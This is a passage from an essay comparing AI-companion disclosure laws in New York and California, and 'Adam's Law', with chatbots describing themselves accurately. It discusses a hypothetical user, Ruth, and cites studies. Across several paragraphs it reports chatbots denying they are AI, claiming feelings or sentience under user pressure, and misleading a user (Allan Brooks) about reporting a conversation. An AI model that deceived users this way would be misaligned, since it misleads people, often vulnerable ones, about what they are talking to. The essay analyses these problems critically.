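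Habituation limits the harm as well as the benefit. A sentence that Ruth no longer reads can't sadden her, make her feel safer about confiding, or remind her to be careful. Her daily notice would probably lose its effect gradually after the first few weeks, as the novelty wore off. Rare reminders would be an exception because nobody gets used to them. New York's three-hour reminder is one of these, so it may still affect the few people who see it.

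California's default one-hour limit stops a child's session regardless of what the child believes about the chatbot or is thinking about at the time. But the child may be just as attached to the companion the next day. Users can ignore a break reminder, but unlike a reminder that the chatbot is a machine, it suggests something to do.

### Rules about what a chatbot may say

The app displays the notice, but the companion goes on talking as before. If the companion tells Ruth that it missed her today, that message competes with the notice at the top of the screen. Some newer laws therefore apply to the companion's own words.

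The Commission's guidelines require providers to ensure a system discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused. Day, the chatbot in Yun and colleagues' month-long study, denied being an AI to the participant who asked about pizza. Her consent form had already stated that Day was an AI, but without that disclosure, the denial could have misled her just as she was checking.

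Adam's Law goes further for children. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent it from expressing romantic interest, flattering a child excessively, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. Saying "Already? I was just about to tell you something" to a twelve-year-old could well break the rule on breaks. The law doesn't protect Ruth from that remark unless her app treats every user as a child to avoid checking ages.

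New York has passed a stricter law, *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it bars 12 categories of unsafe features and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Operators may provide these features only after establishing, by an approved method, that the user isn't a minor. An adult who won't prove her age could therefore get the restricted version too.

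That version would barely be a companion. It couldn't state or imply that it was alive, had human emotions or had a personal relationship with Ruth, and it couldn't ask unprompted questions about her feelings. It also couldn't use anything personal she had told it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, so she would have to explain the quarrel with her sister from the beginning every night.

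The law also covers outputs suggesting that the companion is a "real or fictional" character who is human. Read literally, this could stop a chatbot from playing Juliet for a pupil rehearsing Romeo. Clark and Fischer's account of depictions suggests why such a rule is hard to draft. When an actor says "I am the Prince of Denmark", the audience knows it is a line in a play. The same words would mislead a listener who had stepped out of the story and sincerely wanted to know who was speaking. A better rule would depend on whether the user is asking sincerely or as part of the story, but a chatbot can't always tell, and with a companion the user may not be sure either.

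Kirk and colleagues' trial gives some evidence that what a model says about itself matters. But the relationship-seeking AI in the trial was warm, curious and humorous, and it also claimed to have experiences, so the trial can't show what banning those claims alone would achieve. JCOTS says there is little evidence so far that particular design features cause harm, but it recommends legislating anyway because waiting also has drawbacks.

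Banning false claims of human experience could make some people less aware that they are talking to a machine, because implausible claims, such as Day's about making coffee, seem to remind them of it. A companion that made no such claims would be more honest, but it might also be easier to spend time with. Preventing false beliefs is a good reason for the ban whether or not it reduces attachment.

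New York's law also treats the companion's "non-sentient nature" as a fact, although philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be conscious and how anyone would know. A chatbot can be accurate without settling this question. It can say that it is an AI, that it learned from human writing how people describe their feelings, and that its saying "I'm sad" is therefore poor evidence that it feels sad.

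### A notice or an accurate answer

A chatbot could describe itself accurately when the subject comes up, instead of on a timer. The table compares what the user would get from each approach at four moments, three involving Ruth and one from Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT.

| Moment | A timed notice | An accurate reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth asks if it missed her today | It is not human | It was not waiting or thinking about her between conversations |
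| Brooks asks if it has reported their conversation | It is not human | It has no way to report a conversation to anybody |
| Ruth says she will stop drinking tomorrow | It is not human | Stopping suddenly can be dangerous, it cannot examine her, and she should see a doctor first |
| Ruth wonders if an employee is typing | It is not human | Software writes the replies, though staff may be able to read the conversation |

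The notice helps only with the question about the employee, and only if it appears while she is wondering. The accurate replies address mistakes that people can make even when they know they are talking to a machine. Brooks's case is the clearest example, because one honest sentence could have corrected him when he asked about the report. Users should also be less likely to stop noticing accurate replies, since each one responds to something they have just said.

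It is hard to get a model to give these reminders reliably. The model has to recognise when one is needed, which is easy when Ruth asks a direct question and hard when she only hints. It also has to stay honest with a user who wants a different answer. In Kirk and colleagues' simulations, models whose manner was set by written instructions readily changed it when the user asked. A company that adds "be honest about what you are" to its companion's instructions may find that the model stops following it with the users who most want to hear that they are loved. Similarly, in Moore and colleagues' chat logs, chatbots were more likely to claim sentience shortly after a user had treated them as a person. Models trained to be candid might resist this pressure better, much as the steered models did in Kirk and colleagues' simulations, but those simulations tested warmth and not honesty.

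An accurate answer can also hurt more than a notice does. Ruth can dismiss a banner as a legal precaution more easily than she can dismiss her companion's own statement that it wasn't thinking about her. Users already dislike stock refusals and sudden changes of tone. But the reply needn't be cold. A companion could say that it doesn't think about her between conversations, and then ask how the day with her sister went. A short randomised trial could test whether people find candour easier to bear in that form.

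Ruth also may not act on an accurate answer. She could believe the model when it says it didn't miss her and still stay for another hour, as she could after reading a notice. Candour about feelings may therefore do little to reduce attachment. It should do more when Ruth has a decision to make, because advice such as "see a doctor before you stop drinking" gives her a way to act on the knowledge that she is talking to software.

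Regulators will find it much easier to enforce notices than truthful conduct. An inspector can check within a minute whether an app shows the notice. The inspector would have to hold or simulate many long conversations, and repeat them for every new version of the model, to find out whether a companion stays truthful several hours in with a user who is begging it not to be. Adam's Law takes a step toward such testing by requiring risk assessments before release and independent audits. But it requires only reasonable measures, so an operator whose companion sometimes tells a child that it has feelings may still be complying with the law.
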